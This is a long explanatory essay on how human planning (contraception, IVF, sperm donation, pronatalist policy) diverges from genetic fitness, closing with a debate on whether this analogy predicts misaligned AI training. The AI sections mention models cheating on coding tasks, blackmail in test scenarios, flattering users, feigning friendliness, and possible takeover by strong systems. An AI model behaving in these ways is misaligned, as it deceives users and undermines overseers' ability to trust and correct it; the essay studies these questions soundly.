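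People had more room to improve contraceptive substances but made little progress. An Egyptian papyrus from about 1850 BC recommends crocodile dung, and a later one recommends a mixture that includes acacia, dates and honey. Fermenting acacia can produce lactic acid, which harms sperm, so the second recipe may have helped a little. Even in the early twentieth century, many doctors told couples that sex was least likely to cause pregnancy in the middle of a woman's cycle, which is when she is most fertile.

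Copying works badly for contraception because couples can't easily tell whether a method works. An archer sees within seconds where his arrow lands. But suppose fertile couples have a 20% chance of conceiving each month and rely on a useless charm. About 26% of them would still get through six months without a pregnancy ($0.8^6$). They could then recommend the charm to their friends, and it could spread for generations.

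### How the pill came about

The contraceptive pill came from a directed search. Margaret Sanger, an American campaigner for birth control, wanted a method that women could control themselves. Around 1951 she asked the biologist Gregory Pincus whether he could develop one. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy widow, became the main funder in 1953 and eventually gave about two million dollars.

Biologists already knew that injections of the hormone progesterone stop rabbits from ovulating. Pincus's colleague Min Chueh Chang confirmed this, but progesterone worked poorly when swallowed. Chemists at drug companies had recently made similar compounds that worked by mouth, mainly to treat menstrual and other gynecological problems. Chang tested nearly 200 compounds on animals and found three that looked especially promising. In late 1954, the gynecologist John Rock began giving these three to 50 women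 in Massachusetts, and the compounds suppressed ovulation.

Massachusetts had strict laws against contraception, so the team began its first large trial in Puerto Rico in 1956. The researchers didn't tell the women that the drug was experimental, and they played down reports of nausea, dizziness and headaches. American regulators approved the pill for menstrual disorders in 1957 and for contraception in 1960, about nine years after Sanger approached Pincus.

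Even this search relied partly on trial and luck. Early batches of the drug contained a little estrogen left over from manufacturing. When chemists removed most of it, women began bleeding between periods, so the team put a measured amount back. Chang's screening, like the wheel experiment, involved trying many options and keeping the best. But he could check whether a rabbit had ovulated and compare it with untreated rabbits, while a couple using a charm could only wait to see whether the woman became pregnant.

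Margaret Sanger and John Rock, who helped develop the birth control pill, weren't trying to reduce their own fitness. Sanger had three children and Rock had five. The pill mainly affected the fertility of women they never met.

### Technology that keeps children alive

Long before the pill, people began developing technology that helped more children survive. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty-five today.

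Sanitation shows that people can plan well with a wrong theory. Many supporters of the great sewers that London built in the 1860s believed that bad smells caused disease. The sewers removed the smell and also kept sewage out of much of the drinking water, which helped to end cholera in the city. The number of lives such projects saved is very uncertain. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later reexamined the evidence and found that neither water treatment nor other public health measures contributed substantially to the decline.

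Vaccines began with a folk practice. People in parts of Asia and Africa deliberately infected healthy people with material from smallpox sores, which usually caused a milder illness and left them immune. In 1796, the English doctor Edward Jenner tested a rural belief that cowpox, a much safer disease, also protected people. Later researchers searched for vaccines against other diseases much more systematically. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives over the previous fifty years, 146 million of them children under five.

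Synthetic fertilizer probably had an even larger effect on human numbers. Plants need nitrogen, which farmers had supplied with manure, certain crops and imported minerals. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The company BASF then tested thousands of catalysts to make the process cheap enough for industry, and its chemists found a good one decades before anyone understood in detail how it worked. Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40% of the world's population at the end of the twentieth century depended on this process for food, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the figure at 48% for 2008. That would be more than three billion people, although some of them might have been fed without the fertilizer if people had eaten less meat and farmed more land.

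World population rose from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today, which Cannell counts as a success for evolution. Much of this growth happened because death rates fell before birth rates did. Suppose women have five children each and 40% survive to become parents, so each couple replaces itself. If technology raises survival to 80% and births stay the same for two generations, the population doubles twice. If births then fall to 1.6 per woman and survival rises to 98%, each generation is 78% as large as the last, and the population takes nearly six generations to shrink to its original size.

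In this simplified example, planning raises the human population for about sixty years and then lowers it for much longer. In real populations, these stages overlapped, because vaccines and fertilizer kept saving lives while contraceptives spread.

### Planning for other people

Nobody could have planned the contraceptive pill alone. It required chemists to make hormones, biologists to test them, money, trials and factories. Many of the people involved had aims other than contraception, such as treating menstrual problems or making a profit. A population can therefore gain a very effective way to limit births even if none of its members could have worked it out from scratch.

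This makes planning hard to measure one person at a time. A woman may choose the pill after a five-minute talk with her doctor, but those five minutes don't include Chang's years of work. If we count his work, we could also count that of the chemists who supplied him, the farmers who fed them and the people who invented farming. We would soon be counting most of human history, including a lot of copying and luck.

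If Sanger and McCormick had never pursued a contraceptive pill, another team would probably have developed one some years later, since the compounds already existed. Their plans may have changed the date more than the eventual outcome. The outcome would have differed more if nobody had looked for better contraceptives at all.

The people who use a technology may do little planning themselves. In 1850, a woman who enjoyed sex with her husband and gave no thought to family size would probably have had many children and seen several die. Her descendant today may have the same drives and think about family size just as little, but a contraceptive implant keeps her childless by default, and any child she has later will almost certainly survive childhood.

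## Fertility treatment, sperm donation and pronatalism

People also use planning to have children they otherwise wouldn't have. KFF Health News' *High Fertility Costs Push Americans Abroad for IVF Treatment* describes Emilie and Justin Solomon, a Florida couple who needed in vitro fertilization (IVF) because he had had testicular cancer in his late teens. Their first quote in Florida was $40,000 for one round. They made two trips to Greece instead, paid about $12,000 plus travel, and now have a son. If they had only followed their drives, they would probably have had no children together.

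### Fertility treatment and its limits

In IVF, a woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once. Doctors collect the eggs, fertilize them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to her uterus. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and an estimated 13 to 17 million had been born by 2024 (Lyne, *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, 2025). In 2024, IVF accounted for 3.2% of British births (HFEA, *Fertility treatment 2024*, 2026), and the annual number of IVF babies from American clinics passed 100,000 for the first time (ASRM, *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF*, 2026).

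The chance of success falls steeply with a woman's age. The American figures come from a summary of SART's *National Summary Report 2023* (2025). All the figures except Lyne's are for women using their own eggs; Lyne doesn't specify whose eggs were used.

| Measure | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| US: live births per planned egg collection | 53% (under 35) | 4% (over 42) |
| UK: births per embryo transferred | 38% (18–34) | 8% (43–44) |
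| Australia: live births per cycle started | 30% (35) | 10% (42) |

The rows aren't comparable. One egg collection can produce several embryos, which doctors transfer one after another, so the American measure can include more attempts.

KFF Health News cites a study of insured Americans that put the cost of one cycle at over $29,000, about 35% of the median household income. With genetic testing, storage, pregnancy care and delivery, the total can exceed $54,000 per birth.

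Women can also freeze eggs to use later. UCLA Health reports that elective egg freezing cycles in the United States rose from 4,153 in 2014 to 16,436 in 2021. Only 5.7% of women who froze eggs between 2014 and 2016 had returned to use them within five to seven years. *Outcomes of female fertility preservation with cryopreservation of oocytes or embryos* reports that in a Dutch group that included women with cancer or other medical reasons for freezing, 12.3% returned within five years and 25.5% within ten. Some of the women who didn't return may have conceived without the eggs, and some may still be looking for a partner.

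Freezing eggs doesn't guarantee a child. *No guarantees* describes a New York clinic where 51% of patients who first froze eggs before age 38 had a live birth, compared with 23% of those who first froze them at 41 or later.

The option of treatment may even reduce births if it encourages people to wait, as Georgina Chambers, who worked on the global estimate, warns in Lyne. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 women put off trying for a child until 40, and 40 of them then can't conceive naturally. If each of those 40 has three rounds of IVF with a 15% chance of success per round (the real figure for 40-year-olds in Australia), about 39% of them will have a baby, leaving 25 of the 100 childless. Fewer would have had trouble conceiving at 32. Chambers says IVF is good at resolving childlessness, especially in younger women, but not at raising the average number of children per woman.

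### What patients want

Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would see no point in raising a child conceived from strangers' eggs and sperm. *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 195 people who had just started attending two Belgian fertility clinics. Almost all (98%) preferred a child genetically related to both partners, and about a third said they wanted only such a child.

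The patients cared more about their partner being a genetic parent than about being one themselves. A partner's genes add nothing to one's own fitness, so the wish for a genetic child doesn't seem to be mainly a wish for fitness. Their most important reason for wanting a genetic child was to experience a natural process, which included conceiving through sex and having a child who represented the couple's union. They also worried about legal uncertainty and about a donor interfering. Passing on their genes came in the third of four levels of importance.

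Most also believed they needed a genetic tie to fulfill at least some of their other wishes, such as experiencing a child's love. Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research finding that donor conception doesn't harm long-term family relationships, so this belief may often be mistaken.

In a second survey, *The relative importance of genetic parenthood*, Hendriks, van Wely and colleagues (2019) had 173 people with severe infertility choose between hypothetical treatments. They would give up genetic parenthood for a saving of €3,500, an 18% higher pregnancy rate or a 3.6% lower risk to the child's health. Real decisions may be harder than choices on a questionnaire. Even so, a person who cared only about passing on their genes would refuse all three offers, since they would gain nothing from having somebody else's genetic child.

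The last trade resembles a thought experiment in *A lot of people want kids*, from If Anyone Builds It, about a safe treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and protects the child from every illness. The piece predicts that many parents would be thrilled. No one can test this prediction yet, but the Belgian and Dutch patients who would give up a genetic tie for better health make it more plausible.

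Far fewer people adopt than have IVF. About 3,000 children a year leave care in England through adoption, compared with about 21,400 IVF births in the whole UK. But few children are available for adoption and agencies screen applicants closely, so these figures don't measure how many people would be willing to adopt.

A commenter under dynomight's post on human alignment suggested that people insist on having a real child. The commenter wrote that most people accept a pill that allows sex without children, but would find it deeply wrong to take a pill that produced the feelings of parenthood without a child. An adopted child would satisfy that wish without raising the parents' genetic fitness.

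### Men with hundreds of children

Sperm donation is a better test of whether anyone wants fitness for its own sake, because it separates genetic parenthood from raising a child. The best-documented recent case is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who began donating in 2007. BioEdge's *Dutch sperm donor who fathered hundreds of children ordered to stop* (2025) reports that the Netherlands barred him from donating to its clinics in 2017, after it emerged that he had more than 100 children. He kept donating through online forums and foreign sperm banks.

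DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* (2023) reports that Dutch guidelines recommend at most 25 children in 12 families per donor, to prevent half-siblings from unknowingly having children together. In 2023, a court in The Hague ordered Meijer to stop donating sperm, finding that the privacy interests of the children and their parents outweighed his. Al Jazeera's *Sperm donor who fathered at least 550 kids banned by Dutch court* gives the penalty as €100,000 for each breach. Dutch News' *Mass sperm donor ordered to remove videos or face €100,000 fine* (2025) reports that a court told him in 2025 to stop posting videos aimed at the children and their parents.

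Meijer's lawyer told the court in 2023 that Meijer wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise have children. According to The Nightly's *Jonathan Meijer*, some of the mothers accuse him of narcissism in a documentary about him. NL Times reports that he has praised past families that had up to 15 children. It also reports that he puts the number of his own children at 550, while the documentary's makers claim 3,000. None of this shows that he set out to spread his genes, since a wish to help, to be admired or to be important could each lead a man to donate hundreds of times.

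Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, said in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children through sperm donation. By his account, he first donated because a friend needed help having a baby, and a clinic doctor then told him that donating more was his civic duty. He later offered to pay for IVF for women who used his sperm, which comes closer to what a fitness maximizer would do, but he said he did it because healthy sperm was in short supply.

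A sperm donor who has many children may not have planned to. In 2025, European public broadcasters reported that clinics in several countries had conceived at least 197 children with one man's sperm, which a Danish sperm bank had distributed. He didn't know that he carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of cancer. A donor like him may never learn how many children he has.

### Why so few men donate without limit

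*Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* calls mass sperm donation "the winning move in the evolutionary game" and suggests that humans haven't been smart long enough to evolve a desire to do it. Dynomight adds that selection for any genes that led men to donate this way would be astronomically strong. If a dominant gene causes a man to have 550 children by donation, half of them inherit it and half of those are sons, so he has about 137 sons with the gene. If each son does the same, the man has about 18,800 grandsons with it and 2.6 million great-grandsons.

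The number of women who want donor sperm limits how much men can raise their fitness by donating. HFEA figures imply that about 3,500 British births in 2024 came from donor sperm. Clinics registered 800 new sperm donors that year, so if the numbers stay steady, each donor will have an average of about four British children. Many will also have children abroad, because 57% of the new donors came through sperm imports. Four extra children would more than double most men's fitness, but a donor who has 550 takes births that other donors would have had. British clinics may use each donor's sperm for at most ten families.

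Few men seem to want the offspring they could have through sperm donation. Only 300 to 400 new donors a year come from within the UK, where roughly 400,000 boys turn 18 each year, so about one man in a thousand becomes a donor. In a study of applicants to a large Danish sperm bank, fewer than 4% became donors, and over half withdrew or stopped responding. If a similar proportion of British applicants become donors, perhaps one man in forty applies, and some of those apply for the money.

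If Anyone Builds It points out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who cared about genetic fitness would pay the banks. The payment partly compensates donors for medical tests, repeated visits and the possibility that a child will contact them in 18 years. But people pay a lot for things they really want, and nobody hears of men bidding to become donors. Women have even more reason to hesitate, since egg donation involves hormone injections and a minor operation.

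*A lot of people want kids* also says that most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children. Some came closer than modern men do, such as Moulay Ismail, a sultan who ruled Morocco around 1700 and reportedly had hundreds of children with the women of his harem. But lust and the wish for status can explain a harem, and they give men little reason to donate sperm.

Sperm donation is good evidence about what men want, because it takes a few hours and leaves them free to live as they like. But only a few men could ever have hundreds of children this way, so it is poor evidence about how far men in general fall short of the genetic fitness they could achieve.

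### Governments that want more births

Governments usually want more births because they need future workers and taxpayers, and they don't care whose genes the babies carry. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová studied Spain's payment of €2,500 per birth, which began in 2007. Births rose by about 3% after the payment began and fell by about 6% after the government cancelled it. The demographer Lyman Stone reviewed many studies and estimated that benefits worth an extra 10% of a household's income raise birth rates by between 0.5% and 4.1%.

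Longer leave and better childcare have similarly modest effects. Austria extended parental leave from one year to two in 1990, and Rafael Lalive and Josef Zweimüller found that about three more mothers in every hundred had another child within ten years. In western Germany, Stefan Bauernschuster, Timo Hener and Helmut Rainer estimated that extending public childcare to another 10% of young children raised births by about 3%.

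Hungary has tried harder than most countries to raise its birth rate. It offers loans that the state forgives after a third child, and it exempts mothers of four from income tax for life, an exemption it later began extending to mothers with fewer children. Total fertility rose from about 1.25 in 2010 to about 1.6 in 2021, but fell below 1.4 by 2024. In the Czech Republic, which had no comparable program, fertility rose from about 1.5 to 1.8 over the same years and then also fell below 1.4. Hungary's policies may have helped, but some of the rise probably came from women across the region having children they had postponed.

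By the usual count, South Korea has spent well over $200 billion since 2006 trying to raise its birth rate, yet fertility fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. The rate rose to 0.75 in 2024, and births increased again in 2025. The government had expanded its support for parents, but couples were also holding weddings they had put off during the pandemic, and an unusually large group of women born in the early 1990s had reached their thirties.

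Some governments help pay for fertility treatment. KFF Health News reports that the White House expects drug discounts it negotiated to save patients up to $2,200 per IVF cycle. Chambers thinks funding IVF is not a particularly effective way to raise a country's birth rate.

The largest sudden increase in fertility followed a policy that stopped people from carrying out their plans to limit births. In 1966, Romania's communist government banned most abortions, which couples relied on heavily because contraceptives were scarce. Total fertility rose from 1.9 to about 3.7 within a year. Couples then largely overcame the policy by finding other ways to avoid births, including illegal abortions that killed thousands of women, and fertility fell for most of the next two decades.

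### What pronatalists say and do

Self-described pronatalists want other people to have more children and often have large families themselves. Elon Musk, who has at least 14 children, says that falling birth rates threaten civilization. Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for higher birth rates, have used IVF for their own family and said they want at least seven children. They mostly talk about preserving cultures and innovation, although one of their calculations is about descendants. If they had eight children, and each descendant did the same for eleven generations, the last generation would number

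$$8^{11} \approx 8.6 \text{ billion}$$

which is more than the present world population. But each person in that generation would carry only about one part in two thousand of Malcolm Collins's genome by descent ($1/2^{11}$), if the descendants never married each other. Adding up all those fragments gives the equivalent of about four million copies of his genome. That would still be an enormous gain in fitness, but the plan depends on convincing ten later generations to follow it. Parents can't pass on a plan as reliably as a gene, since children may reject it.

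The Collinses are unusual in using planning to have more descendants, but that doesn't make them fitness maximizers. A couple who cared only about fitness would use donors and surrogates as often as they could afford to. They also wouldn't encourage other people to have children, because fitness depends on relative gene frequency, and other people's children reduce their own family's share of the population.

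### Choosing between embryos

The Collinses also had their embryos tested before choosing which to use. IVF patients can have embryos tested for missing or extra chromosomes, serious inherited diseases and, increasingly, polygenic scores. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants on traits such as height or the risk of diabetes. Dynomight counts embryo selection as evidence that people still pursue fitness, since parents consciously choose genes that in effect make their children fitter.

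Choosing among IVF embryos by genetic testing sometimes increases the parents' genetic fitness. A couple who both carry a gene for a fatal childhood disease can avoid having a child who dies of it. Avoiding a disease that begins at 70 has hardly any effect on fitness. Parents who select for educational success may end up with fewer grandchildren, because the genetic variants associated with more schooling have also been associated with having fewer children in Iceland and the United States. This effect would be tiny, partly because the genetic scores used to choose embryos predict so little. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points.

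Testing embryos can also lower the number of babies born. In a Chinese trial of 1,212 women, 77% of those whose doctors screened embryos for chromosome problems had a live birth, compared with 82% of those whose doctors didn't. Clinics discard embryos that fail the test, though a few might have become healthy children. So whether embryo selection raises fitness depends on what the parents select for and how many embryos they can spare.

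### Correction that nobody plans

Fertility could recover even if nobody tried to raise it, because people who have large families supply more of the next generation. The Amish, a Protestant group that avoids much modern technology, numbered fewer than 10,000 in North America a century ago and about 400,000 in 2024. Their population doubles roughly every twenty years, because couples have many children, most of whom stay in the church. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel have between six and seven children on average. People in these communities plan farms, weddings and schooling, but parents who have large families while following their religion aren't trying to change the makeup of the population.

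If the Amish kept growing at the same rate, there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries. That probably won't happen, since farmland is limited and communities change. The Hutterites once averaged more than ten children, but their average fell by about half in the later twentieth century. A religious group can also have large families without growing if many of the children leave.

High fertility could spread in a similar way through genes. Twin studies have estimated the heritability of number of children (the proportion of the variation in a population that goes along with genetic differences) at between near zero and about a half, depending on when and where the twins lived. The genetic variants that researchers have identified so far explain less than 1% of the variation.

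A standard equation from animal breeding shows why even low heritability could matter. If people average $\bar{n}$ children with variance $\sigma^2$, parents of large families count more heavily in the next generation, and the expected rise per generation is

$$R = h^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{n}}$$

where $h^2$ is the heritability. Suppose the average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the fraction is $1.44/1.6 = 0.9$. With a heritability of 0.1, fertility rises by 0.09 children per generation and takes between five and six generations to get back to 2.1. With 0.3, it takes about two.

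Collins and Page (2019) apply this kind of reasoning to the United Nations' population forecasts, which assume that fertility in countries past the demographic transition settles near a long-term level. Collins and Page instead let fertility rise as children from larger families, who partly inherit the tendency to have more children, make up more of the population. They conclude that the world's population will grow larger than the UN forecasts.

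This assumes that what leads to large families today will still do so in later generations. A woman in 1950 might have had five children because she disliked contraception, while her granddaughter, who dislikes it just as much, might have an implant and one child. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model family size as part of a lifestyle that people learn from their parents and from others. In the model, fertility rises over time when children tend to resemble their parents and no new lifestyles appear. But if new lifestyles with few children keep appearing quickly, low fertility can persist, because people adopt the next one before the families that resisted the last one make up most of the population.

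Recent history fits the second case better. Birth rates have fallen for two centuries in some countries, even though large families produced more of each new generation. But two centuries is only about seven generations, and appealing new ways to avoid having children may eventually appear less often.

### Comparing births gained and births prevented

According to Lyne, one IVF baby is born every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year. The world has about 132 million births a year. If contraception prevented only 27% of potential births, the average that Bongaarts found in 36 mostly poorer countries, it would prevent about 49 million a year, more than fifty for each IVF baby. The true ratio is probably higher, since contraception is more common in most richer countries and some IVF patients would have conceived anyway. Even if pronatalist policies raised births by 5% in every country, they would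 add only 6.6 million a year.

This comparison leaves out couples who stop using contraception to have a baby. They also plan, and might have remained childless if they hadn't. If we took lifelong contraception as the baseline, planning would account for most births in rich countries.

The effect of planning on fitness depends on people's goals. Most people want a few children, so planning reduces births among those who would otherwise have more and increases them among those who would otherwise have fewer. Hendriks and colleagues cite an estimate that one in ten couples trying to conceive has fertility problems. Suppose that, without planning, 90 of 100 couples would have eight children each and the other ten would have none. If all of them want two and plan successfully, the fertile couples have 540 fewer children in total and the infertile couples have 20 more. Planning reduces the total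 from 720 children to 200 because far more couples would otherwise have had more than two children than fewer.

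## Whether the human case carries over to trained AI systems

Planning lowers human fertility because people plan for goals that only loosely track fitness. AI systems could repeat the pattern if training left them with goals that only loosely track what their designers wanted. Most current systems are neural networks, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's errors on some examples, shifts every parameter slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this with new examples. A language model first learns to predict text this way, and developers then train it further by rewarding the answers or actions they prefer.

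Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues that AI training differs so much from natural selection that human evolution is almost no guide to how it will turn out.

### Two levels of learning

Natural selection doesn't act directly on what people want. It changes which genes are common, and the genes help build a brain with certain learning rules and certain rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness. The brain then learns from a lifetime of experience. If $g$ is a genome, $e$ is the surroundings someone grows up in and $L$ is the growth and learning in between, the adult brain is

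$$w = L(g, e)$$

Selection can change $w$ only by changing $g$. Gradient descent changes $w$ itself, step by step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the network's errors, $\nabla \ell$ is how they change with each parameter, and $\eta$ is the size of the step.

Pope assumes that a brain updates itself about twice a second, which comes to more than a billion updates in a 20-year generation. In that time, evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes. When people die, their learning is lost, except for what others picked up from them. Pope calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if it preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn. That would help explain why contraceptives arrived long before selection could adapt human drives to them. He sees no such imbalance in AI development, where most of the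 computing goes into adjusting the system that people will use.

Pope therefore compares training with learning within a lifetime. A woman who grew up loving dogs will probably want dogs to exist in the future, and would still want that if she became very powerful. He adds that there are billions of people to study, while the human species evolved only once. He roughly weighted the evidence on how a system's values relate to whatever shaped them, giving 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and 36% to everything else, such as economics and machine learning results. He later moved much of the weight to machine learning.

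Learning within a lifetime also produces divergence, as Pope acknowledges. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love, although pleasure is much of what trained them. The comparison also lacks a clear standard like genetic fitness, which biologists can count. One commenter asked what human learning is supposed to aim at, since if human values are just whatever people learn, it is no surprise that people learn them.

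Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, against Pope, that training a network is more like evolution than like human learning. Developers train a network before using it, while people never stop learning, and a language model needs far more text than any person reads. Another commenter compared evolution to the whole field of AI research, which picks the learning rules and rewards, and a human lifetime to a single training run. Under that comparison, an AI system could diverge from what scored best in training, from what its developers intended, or from both. People diverge in both ways when they refuse the button and use contraception.

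### A small genome and a large network

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also stress how directly training acts. They point out that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that the brain has learned, so selection can influence motives only coarsely. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, which they think makes behavior follow training much more closely and predictably. Barnett also made the 2019 objection to calling humans mesa-optimizers. All three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

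Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept the difference but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The 405 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares think the small genome is part of the reason some people are honest. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and the genome had no room for complete instructions on how to lie, so it was simpler to build people who really were good friends. A large network has room for a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to produce friendly answers without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk will say without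 getting drunk.

Direct adjustment does make it easier to remove a fault that shows up during training. A harmful gene can persist for thousands of years, while gradient descent starts correcting a wrong answer immediately. But gradient descent corrects only behavior on the training examples, and a larger network has more ways to get those examples right. The explanation of friendship is more speculative. Lions also have a small genome, and they routinely kill each other's cubs, according to the supplement itself.

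### Whether a system can represent its designers' aims

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not want it, and selection could not strengthen a desire that did not exist. A language model, by contrast, learns from text what honesty and human welfare are. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an online essay, points out that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive fitness on request. Training might therefore be able to give a model motives based on the right concept.

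However, a model can understand a goal without having it. The same essay says that a model could memorize a document describing the values its developers want and still play a malicious character from its training data. Human ancestors understood what grandchildren were, yet they didn't evolve to want them above all else. The person who made this point was objecting to the claim that developers can simply turn up a model's kindness because it knows what kindness is. Some of the suggested reasons for the human failure could apply to AI too. Working out which friendships would lead to more grandchildren took thinking time that people needed for other things, and a model also has limited computing for each decision. Selection and training also both tend to reuse whatever is already there.

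The order of events is more favorable for language models. In humans, drives came before reasoning. A language model learns most of its concepts before developers start rewarding it for particular behavior, so the rewards can strengthen something better than a crude cue. This advantage would be smaller for a system that learned mainly from rewards, because it might acquire habits before it understood much.

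### Checking and retraining

Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress, devise clever tests and make changes. AI developers can do all of this, which is why some critics prefer to compare AI training with animal breeding. Breeders choose which behavior to favor and what surroundings the animals live in. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses the example of dogs, many breeds of which hardly ever attack people unprompted. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts each parameter in a helpful direction, so training should work even better than breeding.

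The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners it liked more. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, also prefers the comparison with breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities far exceeded those of current humans.

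Retraining depends on someone noticing the fault. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, because nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. The failure became much less common when they put the coin in random places in a small proportion of training levels. This fix was easy once they had thought of moving the coin, but a language model's training data must contain many such coincidences, and developers can't think of them all in advance.

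### New surroundings

People who use the human example often say that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another. Pope replies that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. In the notation above, a modern adult is $L(g, e')$, the product of learning afresh in new surroundings $e'$, rather than the old $w$ moved to a new place. To see what deployment does, one would have to bring a thirty-year-old forager from the distant past to a modern city.

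Pope's reply works better for some motives than for others. A lawyer's wish to become a partner depends heavily on where she grew up, but the mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt respond to polarized light with little or no learning. Their case very closely resembles training a system in one environment and deploying it in another. A baby's liking for sweet things is probably more like the mayflies' response than the lawyer's ambition.

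AI systems may face a larger change than either. One participant in the debate compared the options technology gave people with those an AI would gain by going from answering questions to running its own machines. It is hard to test in advance how a system would use that much power. A man told that he had become emperor of the galaxy wouldn't believe it, so the experiment would show little about what he would do as emperor.

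Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, during which people can still find and fix problems, and they credit this process with making OpenAI's models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evidence from weaker systems can't settle how a system will behave once it is strong enough to take over. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the first system able to take over will behave like earlier ones.

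### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book

The chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that relies most on evolution is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Barnett and colleagues object that it consists largely of parables and reports almost no experiments. The supplement does list misbehavior by real systems, such as cheating on coding tasks, blackmail in test scenarios and flattery of users, but Barnett and colleagues consider all of this recognizably human and no evidence of alien motives. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", arguing that a person raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will reliably condemn it too.

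In a reply to their essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. says that upbringing has been much less reliable at preventing sex outside marriage. This suggests that training may predict what people call wrong better than what they do. S.K. also says that GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals, which is hard to describe as a human drive. Even if AI systems had only human drives, that would be limited reassurance, since humans have committed genocide.

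Both sides can cite flattery as evidence. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the book's supplement, compares flattery to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, which helps the squirrel survive the winter whether or not it knows that winter is coming. Suppose that in 95 of 100 training conversations, users reward the answer that helps them, and in the other five they reward a flattering answer that doesn't. A model that always gives the helpful answer earns 95 rewards, while one that always gives the answer users prefer earns 100. Training that favors the second model produces what it rewarded, but not what the developers wanted. The disagreement is partly about whether "what you train for" means the rewards or the intention behind them. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the program missed even the rewarded goal once the level changed.

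The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, thought the comparison with evolution could show that training doesn't automatically produce what one wants in new conditions, but that it was a bad way to judge how hard alignment is. A defender replied that the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and preferences is complicated and poorly understood. On this reading, the book's pessimism comes from further claims, such as that some complications are hard to detect or fix, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. A critic of this defense doubted that most readers would understand the book that way. The defender's reading still seems the most defensible, but those further claims need evidence from AI systems, because evolution doesn't supply it.

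Such evidence was hard to interpret in 2025. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them daily. S.K. answered that no known model could have succeeded, so a lack of attempts proves little. Kraus concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be, and that it was too early for skeptics to say they had been proved right.

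*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the human side of the comparison, objecting to the book's claim that people don't care about their genes. It argues that fitness is about spreading traits, whatever molecules encode them. This objection weakens the thought experiment in which parents let doctors replace a child's DNA. It doesn't affect the example of contraception, since a couple who stop at two children also forgo more children who would have inherited their traits.

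### What a single case can show

Humans show that a selection process can produce a planner whose goals differ from what the process selected for. This remains true despite the differences between evolution and training. But if Sotala is right that fitness was never a single target, humans are a less clear example of missing a target.

One case can't show how often this happens. Suppose we treated evolution and AI training as draws from the same pool, and started out thinking every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After seeing one failure in one try, our probability density for the rate $p$ would be $2p$, and the middle 95% of it would run from

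$$\sqrt{0.025} \approx 16\% \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{0.975} \approx 99\%$$

This range is too wide to be much use, and the differences between evolution and AI training make the human case even less informative about AI.

Many other animals follow proxies, from mayflies to sea turtles, and no known animal has genetic fitness as its goal. These examples strengthen the evidence that natural selection relies on proxies, but they all come from the same kind of process. Humans are the only clear example of a species that plans to avoid having offspring.

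### Which findings depend on evolution

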